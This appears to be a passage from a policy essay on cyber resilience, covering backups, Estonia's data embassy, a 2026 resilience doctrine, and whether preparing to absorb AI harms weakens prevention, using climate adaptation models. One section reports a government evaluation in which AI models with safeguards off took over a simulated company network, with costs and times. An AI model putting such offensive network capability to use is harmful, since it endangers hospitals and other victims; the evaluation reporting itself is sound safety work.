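That figure comes from insurers' data, and organisations that seek a certificate may already be more careful than others. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 organisations without the certificate make a claim each year, compared with 8 of every 10,000 with it. If the certified organisations would have made only 50 claims per 10,000 without the scheme, then the scheme cut their claims from 50 to 8, or by 84%. That would still be very good value for a few hundred pounds, but nobody knows whether 50 is the right number.

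A case in which firms had less choice about certification is more persuasive. The wealth manager St. James's Place required more than 2,000 partner firms to get certified and reported about 80% fewer security incidents afterwards. This is the company's own figure and has no comparison group, so other changes could explain part of the fall.

In 2024 Sophos, which sells security software, published a survey of 2,974 organisations that had suffered ransomware attacks in the previous year. Attackers had tried to compromise the backups of 94% of them, and 57% of those attempts succeeded, so over half of all the victims had compromised backups. Their situation was close to that of the invented hospital, where one password opened both the main systems and the backup.

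| Sophos survey, 2024 | Backups intact | Backups compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost of recovery | $375,000 | $3 million |
| Recovered within a week | 46% | 26% |

The difference in cost probably exaggerates what a good backup is worth, because an attacker who can reach the backups has usually done more damage elsewhere too. Sophos also benefits when customers worry about ransomware. But Tom Meurs, a researcher at the University of Twente, studied attacks known to the Dutch police and an incident-response firm, and also found that victims with usable backups were much less likely to pay. Backups don't undo theft, though, and Conti still had Irish patients' records after the HSE had restored its own copies.

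The hospital's cheapest useful step is to restore one important system from an offline copy every few months and measure how long it takes. Maersk might have discovered in its first such test that it had no backup of its domain controllers.

### Estonia from 2007 to the data embassy

Estonia developed the fullest cyber strategy of any small state after an attack in April 2007. The government had moved a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn, and attackers then flooded the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic for about three weeks. Worldcrunch's *How Estonia became the front line for global cyber war defense* quotes Katrin Vaga, a former journalist who was abroad and couldn't reach her bank account for weeks. The attackers blocked services but destroyed little data, so the damage was milder than what Maersk or the HSE suffered later.

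Estonia then set up a volunteer cyber unit and began hosting NATO's cyber defence centre. Since 2018 it has also kept copies of ten essential databases, including the population, land and business registers, in a data centre in Luxembourg. A treaty protects this "data embassy" much as international law protects an ordinary embassy, so Luxembourg's authorities can't enter without Estonia's permission. The reported cost was €2.2 million for the first five years, or about €0.34 a year for each Estonian.

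The embassy would be valuable if an invader seized the data centres in Tallinn. It would offer less protection against an intruder who can reach both copies through the same network, which is roughly how Maersk lost its domain controllers. A middle power that adopts the idea should therefore also keep some older copies offline.

### The six policies of the 2026 doctrine

The Estonian white paper mentioned earlier, *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, came out in June 2026 and has no legal force. It lists six policies in the order a state should adopt them.

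A government should begin by choosing its minimum viable state, the few functions it can't lose even briefly. A function qualifies only if losing it would directly threaten something like life, public order or the payment system within minutes or hours, and there is no acceptable way to run it at a reduced level.

| Tier | Examples | How long it can be down |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable state | Identity records, control of the power grid, emergency lines, core payment systems | Minutes |
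| Regulated essential services | Tax and benefits, customs, ports, most of the health system | Hours to days |
| Wider economy | Small firms, back offices of local government | As short as practical |

For each function in the top tier, officials record what it depends on, who supplies each dependency and what would replace it if the supply failed, then practise using the replacement. Such a record would probably have exposed the gap in Maersk's backups. It should also limit arguments over money, provided the government caps the number of functions in the top tier before every ministry adds its preferred system.

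The second policy is to strengthen a "National Trust Backbone", meaning the services that prove who someone is, whether a signature is real and what the official registers contain. Concentrating trust in these services makes them a very attractive target, according to the doctrine, so it recommends several separate systems so that no single break-in can disable more than one layer. Having separate systems helped Estonia in 2017, when foreign researchers reported a flaw in the chips of its identity cards and the government suspended the certificates on about 750,000 of them. The country kept working because people had another way to prove their identity online.

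Third, regulated organisations would have to apply a set of basic controls, with independent audits for the most important systems. The regulator could order an unsafe system out of service, as an aviation authority grounds a fleet, or require a switch to a tested fallback.

The fourth policy would give defenders legal power in advance to act within hours inside the country, with courts reviewing their actions afterwards. Defenders would keep a live map of the state's systems, and each year they would lower the limit on how many internet connections and privileged accounts a regulated organisation may have. AI could contain minor incidents without waiting for human approval, though this is risky in places because a false alarm could cut off a hospital.

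The fifth treats the whole population as part of the defence. Professionals would do the daily work, trained reservists would join them in a crisis, and schools would teach everyone to recognise fraud. Allies would share specialists too rare for any one country to employ.

The last policy is to tell the public the truth first. Public bodies and essential operators would disclose serious incidents within 24 hours, and each ministry would have one official channel that people know before a crisis. The doctrine's rationale is that hostile states attack mainly to make a country look broken to its own citizens, so a quick, honest explanation denies them part of what they want.

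All six policies aim to make attacks "non-decisive". Some attacks will succeed, but none should stop the state from working or force it into decisions it wouldn't otherwise make. By that standard, the attack on Maersk was expensive but not decisive. The attack on Costa Rica came much closer to being decisive, because the country had to declare an emergency and lost its normal tax system for two months.

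The doctrine is more convincing on what to do first than on how well it would work. It includes no budget, and no country has tested all six policies together against a serious attack. Some of the people who wrote it would run or sell the systems it recommends. But its order of priorities makes sense for poorer states too. A low-income government could choose five functions, write down what each depends on and practise one fallback a month, long before it could afford a cyber reserve.

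### Less time to install updates

The doctrine cites figures from Mandiant, a company that sells cybersecurity services. The average time between a flaw becoming public and attackers beginning to exploit it fell from about two months in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. These averages leave out most flaws, because attackers never exploit them. The fall came before AI models were good at hacking, so AI can't have caused much of it, though AI may well shorten the time further.

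Suppose the hospital installs updates every 30 days, and a flaw becomes public on a random day between updates. If attackers need two months to exploit a flaw, the hospital always updates first. If they need five days, they can attack before the update when the flaw becomes public on any of 25 days out of 30, or for about 83% of the flaws they exploit. Weekly updates would cut that to two days in seven, or 29%. If attackers need only hours, even daily updates often come too late.

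Many hospital systems can't follow a weekly update schedule. According to the doctrine, companies can test and update browsers and phones very quickly, but medical devices and industrial controllers are slow to fix. A hospital whose scanner no longer gets updates should separate it from the rest of the network and have another way to take urgent images.

### The test of December 2026

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the strongest evidence so far that AI can break into well-protected networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every run they completed, though the network had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median times and costs.

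| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain difficult for much longer. In April, the best model had succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts on an easier network, which did have a planted route. The two Astra models also formed and tested their own theories about where the network was weak, a behavior the institute hadn't seen in its earlier simulations.

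The conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so the results don't show what a member of the public can do with these models. The network had automatic defences, but no security staff were watching it or responding. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they still had no passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or human users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

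The test is therefore good evidence that an AI model that gets a foothold in an unmonitored network can often take over the rest of it. Many regional hospitals have nobody monitoring their networks overnight, so the test's lack of defenders is realistic for them. The test doesn't measure how well a model would do against an alert security team, or how reliably it could get in from outside. The institute plans to test these separately.

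The cost of each attempt may matter more than the success rate. Suppose a successful attack earns a criminal $50,000. If a human team costs $20,000 per attempt, the criminal needs to succeed 40% of the time to break even. At $168 per attempt, one success in about 300 is enough, so town councils and small clinics become worth attacking. Criminals would first need a model this capable without its safeguards. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, such a model could be free to download around the middle of 2027.

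### What AI does for defenders

A defender could spend the same $168 testing its own network. If the hospital attacked a copy of its systems once a week, it would spend about $8,700 a year, plus the wages of whoever fixes what the model finds. Paul Chichester of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI was helping the government uncover flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*.

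So far, defenders seem to have used AI at least as much as criminals have. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, noted that the developers of Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed over a thousand flaws in a month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Horne still expected one within months, because AI can now find old weaknesses on an enormous scale.

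In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Martin reports that the NCSC's Dave Chismon thinks AI favours attackers for now. An attacker can try anything and ignore most failures, while a defender has to test each repair, find a time to restart the system and persuade a manager to accept the interruption. AI speeds up the technical part of this work but does little to help win the manager's approval. A foreign defender can also lose access to its best model, as many did in June.

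The usual security advice has changed less than the threat. When AI models reached real systems during tests last summer, they mostly got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. After the December test, the NCSC told organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* goes further and tells organisations to assume that someone will break in.

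AI strengthens the case for investing in recovery, because a model that discovers unknown flaws can breach an organisation that has installed every update. But recovery is not enough on its own if attacks become frequent. The HSE needed four months to restore its servers, so three such attacks a year would have kept it restoring them all year. In the earlier example, the best amount for the hospital to spend on protection was $5 million. If AI tripled its expected loss to $60 million, that amount would rise to about $12 million, and the offline copies would still cost very little.

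## Whether preparing to absorb harm weakens prevention

A hospital that buys offline backups has less money for everything else, including prevention, but the backups could also change how hard people push for safer AI. If people who feel protected stop asking developers for restraint, a dollar spent on absorbing harm reduces prevention by more than a dollar's worth. The reduction is smaller than that if preparation makes people more alert or harder to bully.

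### How absorption could weaken prevention

Economists call it moral hazard when protection against a loss leads someone to take more risk, usually because an insurer will cover the loss. A country that prepares for AI harms pays for its own backups, but other countries may bear the losses if it then stops pressing for prevention. The country in the break-even example expects to lose 1,000 units to AI, out of 1,000,000 worldwide. A diplomatic campaign that cut global risk by 0.1% would save it 1 unit. If it first halved its own losses through absorption, the same campaign would save it only 0.5. If the campaign cost 0.8, a self-interested government would pay for it before the preparations but not after them, even though the campaign would save other countries 999.

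A country can also do this to itself when its ministries don't coordinate, as in Ihori and McGuire's example of dikes and food stores. They call this "self-inflicted moral hazard" because nobody is trying to shift losses onto others.

Protection can also draw people towards a danger. The American geographer Gilbert White warned in the 1940s that levees encourage building on flood plains, a pattern now known as the levee effect. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began building stronger levees, and developers put thousands of homes on low ground behind them. Many of those homes flooded when levees failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

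Suppose a flood plain holds $100 million of buildings and a flood destroys them in one year out of ten, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. A levee that cuts the chance to one in a hundred reduces the expected loss to $1 million. But if people then put up $2 billion of buildings behind it, the expected loss is $20 million, twice what it was without the levee. The regional hospital could make the same mistake. If rehearsed fallbacks halve the damage from a failed AI agent, and the board then lets agents run three times as many functions, the expected loss rises by half. The time the agents save might justify that increase, just as the value of using the land might justify building behind a levee. The board should recalculate the expected loss each time it gives agents another function.

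Developers might also use society's defences as a reason to release riskier models. OpenAI has argued since at least 2023 that releasing models step by step gives society time to adapt, which is reasonable as long as people adapt between steps. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that governments should choose resilience over limits on who can obtain powerful AI. Neither argument is proof that a developer has released a model it would otherwise have held back.

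If a developer did reason this way, it would matter whose defences it considered. Suppose a new model would bring rich countries $20 billion in benefits and $30 billion in damage. Better defences cut the damage to $5 billion, so the release now looks worthwhile. Poorer countries would get $2 billion in benefits and $10 billion in damage, and many lack the institutions to reduce it. The world as a whole gains $7 billion, but the poorer countries lose $8 billion and nobody has promised to compensate them. Strong defences in rich countries therefore do not justify releasing a model that will also reach poorer ones.

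It is fair to object to giving the least prepared country a veto, since waiting for it would mean waiting forever, and poorer countries lose the benefits of AI while they wait. But a developer should still count the $8 billion and pay for some of the missing defences. Early access for selected defenders, as with Anthropic's Mythos, allows time for repairs, but a clinic with nobody to install them gains little from the delay.

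Leicht sees a related problem for whoever pays, since "no middle power wants to bankroll tech that lets US AI development speed ahead". Suppose a group of countries spends $1 billion on defences that cut its expected damage from $5 billion to $3 billion. If developers respond with riskier models that add $2 billion of expected damage, the group has spent $1 billion and still expects $5 billion of damage. Presenting the spending as protection against AI that the country can't control, as Leicht advises, might persuade a finance minister, but it wouldn't change how developers respond. Leicht also accepts that the work he recommends may reduce governments' immediate interest in safety regulation, but he thinks it is still worth doing.

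### How absorption could help prevention

Attackers have less reason to make an attack that will achieve little. Political scientists call discouraging attacks in this way deterrence by denial. In the earlier example, a human team spent $20,000 on each attempted break-in and earned $50,000 from each success. If half of the attempts lead to a payment, the team makes an average of $5,000 per attempt. If offline backups let more victims refuse to pay, and only a quarter of attempts lead to a payment, the team loses an average of $7,500 per attempt and has reason to stop.

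Cheap AI weakens this kind of deterrence. When criminals can break even with one payment in about 300 attempts, no realistic number of backups will deter them. They may also attack a neighbour without backups instead. Denial probably works better against a hostile government that wants a political concession, because the government gains nothing from an attack that the victim can easily withstand. Denial doesn't deter an AI system that nobody controls. Even where deterrence works, it makes attacks rarer without making the AI less capable, so it isn't prevention in the sense used here.

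Preparing to absorb harm can also help a state bargain. Suppose a safety condition is worth $100 million a year to a government, and the supplier's government threatens to cut off AI services worth $300 million a year unless it drops the condition. The government would give in. If fallbacks would preserve 70% of the services' value, a cut-off would cost only $90 million a year and the government could hold out, though a local AI model would not protect it against tariffs. Leicht thinks middle powers that pursue their own interests might one day be strong enough to influence AI development again. But fallbacks may also make a government less interested in holding out, since it has less to fear from a dangerous model.

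Finally, preparing for a harm may make it feel real. If a hospital moves a patient's appointment to practise working without computers, the patient learns something about AI risk that they would not have learned from a treaty negotiation. Climate researchers have tested whether people who encounter such preparation then want more prevention or only more preparation.

### A model of emission cuts and adaptation

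Climate policy is the best-studied parallel. Cutting emissions benefits every country, while a sea wall benefits mainly the country that builds it. For years many environmentalists avoided talking about adaptation because they feared it would weaken the effort to cut emissions.

Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques (2016), in *Climate Agreements in a Mitigation-Adaptation Game*, examined that fear with a model of identical countries. Each country's payoff is:

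B(Q, x) − C(q) − D(x)

Here q is the country's own emission cuts, Q is the total for all countries, and x is its own adaptation. B is the benefit from both, and C and D are the costs of the cuts and the adaptation. Countries first decide whether to join a coalition. Members then choose the cuts that are best for the coalition, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

The main assumption is that adaptation makes emission cuts less valuable. Suppose floods cost a country $100 million a year, and a global cut in emissions would prevent a tenth of that, so the cut is worth $10 million a year to the country. If sea walls halve the cost of floods, the same cut is worth only $5 million, and the country will pay less for it. In the model, any given coalition and the countries outside it therefore cut emissions less when adaptation is available.

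Adaptation also changes how countries respond to one another. Suppose the others cut one more unit. This shrinks the problem, which lowers the value of a country's own next cut by, say, $1. But the country also needs less adaptation, and each unit of adaptation it drops raises the value of that cut by, say, $2. If it drops a quarter of a unit, the value rises by $0.50, leaving a net loss of $0.50, so the country cuts less and free-rides on the others. If it drops a whole unit, the value rises by $2, leaving a net gain of $1, so it cuts more.

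Bayramoglu and colleagues express this as:

A = B_QQ + (B_xQ)² / (D_xx − B_xx)

B_QQ is the direct effect of others' cuts, −1 in the example. B_xQ is the effect of adaptation on the value of cuts, −2. The denominator measures how quickly extra adaptation stops being worth its cost. A is −1 + 4/8 = −0.5 when the denominator is 8, and −1 + 4/2 = +1 when it is 2. If A is negative, outsiders undo part of what a coalition achieves. If A is positive, they match its cuts, which makes joining more attractive and can support a larger coalition.

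In one set of simulations with ten countries, A was positive in all 2,620 valid runs, but adaptation rarely enlarged the stable coalition, which no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. The coalition had three members in 2,616 runs, the same as without adaptation, and included all ten countries in the other four. In a different set, where A was negative, adaptation sometimes made the coalition smaller. Countries were still better off in total with adaptation in every run, because it protected them from damage at low cost.

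Later studies also give little reason to expect large coalitions. *An Adaptation-Mitigation Game* (Borrero and Rubio, 2021) found that adaptation doesn't promote participation if its effectiveness is realistic. *Adaptation and mitigation strategies against climate change* (Breton and Sbragia, 2025), a survey of such models, reports that with 100 countries, all would join an emissions agreement only if adaptation could remove more than 99.95% of the damage, and that otherwise the stable agreement has three members.

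The order of decisions matters too. Breton and Sbragia describe how a country that adapts before setting its emissions can shift some of the burden onto others. Once it has built sea walls, other countries know it has less reason to cut emissions, so they have to cut more. In their own model, where countries adapt first, an agreement on emissions alone never had more than two members. An agreement that also covered adaptation could include every country if the damage was serious enough. The model assumes identical countries, so it is weak evidence for policy, but it suggests that an AI agreement might hold together better if its members shared defences as well as promising restraint.

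### Experiments on public support

Voters may not reason like the countries in these models. *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate* (Evans, Milfont and Lawrence, 2014) found that people who had thought about adapting their own area to climate change were more willing to reduce their personal emissions. In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (Carrico, Truelove and colleagues, 2015), people read a news article about an irrigation technology. Some versions presented it as a way to cope with drought, others as a way to cut emissions or improve efficiency. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority, but a second experiment did not replicate this. Neither experiment found evidence that the drought version reduced support for cutting emissions.

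*Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti, 2025) reports an experiment with 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers. One group watched a 90-second video on how cover crops, which protect the soil, could make their farms more resilient. Another watched a video on how the same crops help limit climate change, and a third watched nothing. The farmers then rated a national agreement to cut farming emissions on a seven-point scale, and 369 gave answers complete enough to analyse.

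| Group | Share in favour of the agreement | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation video | 75% | 4.92 |
| Emissions video | 66% | 4.80 |
| No video | 54% | 4.47 |

Only the difference between the adaptation video and no video was clearly larger than chance would explain. The adaptation video also made farmers more worried about local effects of climate change, which fits the idea that preparation makes a risk feel real. It didn't persuade those who had strongly opposed the agreement. It also didn't change what farmers did, since about 16% of each group later applied for a subsidy to plant cover crops. This was a weak test of whether preparation weakens prevention, because cover crops store carbon as well as protecting the farm. A video about sea walls might have had a different effect.

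In a German experiment, Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024), in *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, gave 2,182 people €10 each to divide between emission cuts and adaptation in Germany. People who had read that Germany faced a high near-term risk of extreme weather gave €5.33 to emission cuts, while those who had read that the risk was low gave €5.77. Reading about high long-term risks to the whole world had the opposite effect, raising the amount from €5.51 to €5.87.

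These results are compatible, because the Norwegian farmers could support emission cuts more without supporting anything else less, while the Germans had a fixed sum to divide. The German experiment also couldn't test whether alarm makes people willing to spend more overall. If alarm raised the total by more than about 8%, emission cuts would get more money despite their smaller share. But the German experiment is more relevant to a government whose budget won't grow. Drills and warnings about local hospitals may create support for more drills, while people campaigning for a treaty probably need to talk about the world and the long term.

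### How far this carries over to AI

The climate models apply best to harms that both prevention and absorption can reduce. Good backups make it less valuable to stop criminals from getting a hacking model, but not to prevent a permanent loss of control, because backups would be useless afterwards. A government that understands this difference has as much reason as before to press for restraint on the most dangerous systems. The risk is that a government treats "AI safety" as one subject, and that a minister considers it dealt with after announcing a resilience programme.

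Most low-leverage actors also have less preventive effort to lose than countries do in climate policy. Every country has emissions to cut, but the middle power of eight million people has no frontier developer to restrain. It can only join a coalition or offer research and diplomacy. The hospital can do even less to prevent harm, so moral hazard is hardly a reason for it to go without backups. Moral hazard is a bigger concern for the European Union, for countries that make chip equipment, and above all for the United States and China, where a false sense of security could change what developers are allowed to build.

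There is little direct evidence from AI policy, but two recent cases are mildly reassuring. Finland has kept large emergency reserves since the Cold War, and its president still co-wrote the September appeal for mandatory testing of frontier models. The European Commission was preparing to investigate Anthropic only months after the EU's cybersecurity agency had finally got access to Mythos 5. Wanting Anthropic's defensive tools evidently didn't stop the EU from questioning the company's safety. Still, two cases can't rule out quieter pressure elsewhere.

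Nobody seems to have repeated the Norwegian experiment for AI, but the small foundation could fund a version. Researchers could show one group a short film about hospitals preparing for AI-assisted attacks and another group a film on something unrelated, then ask both whether they support binding limits on frontier developers. With 1,500 people in each group, the experiment would have nearly an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point change in support.
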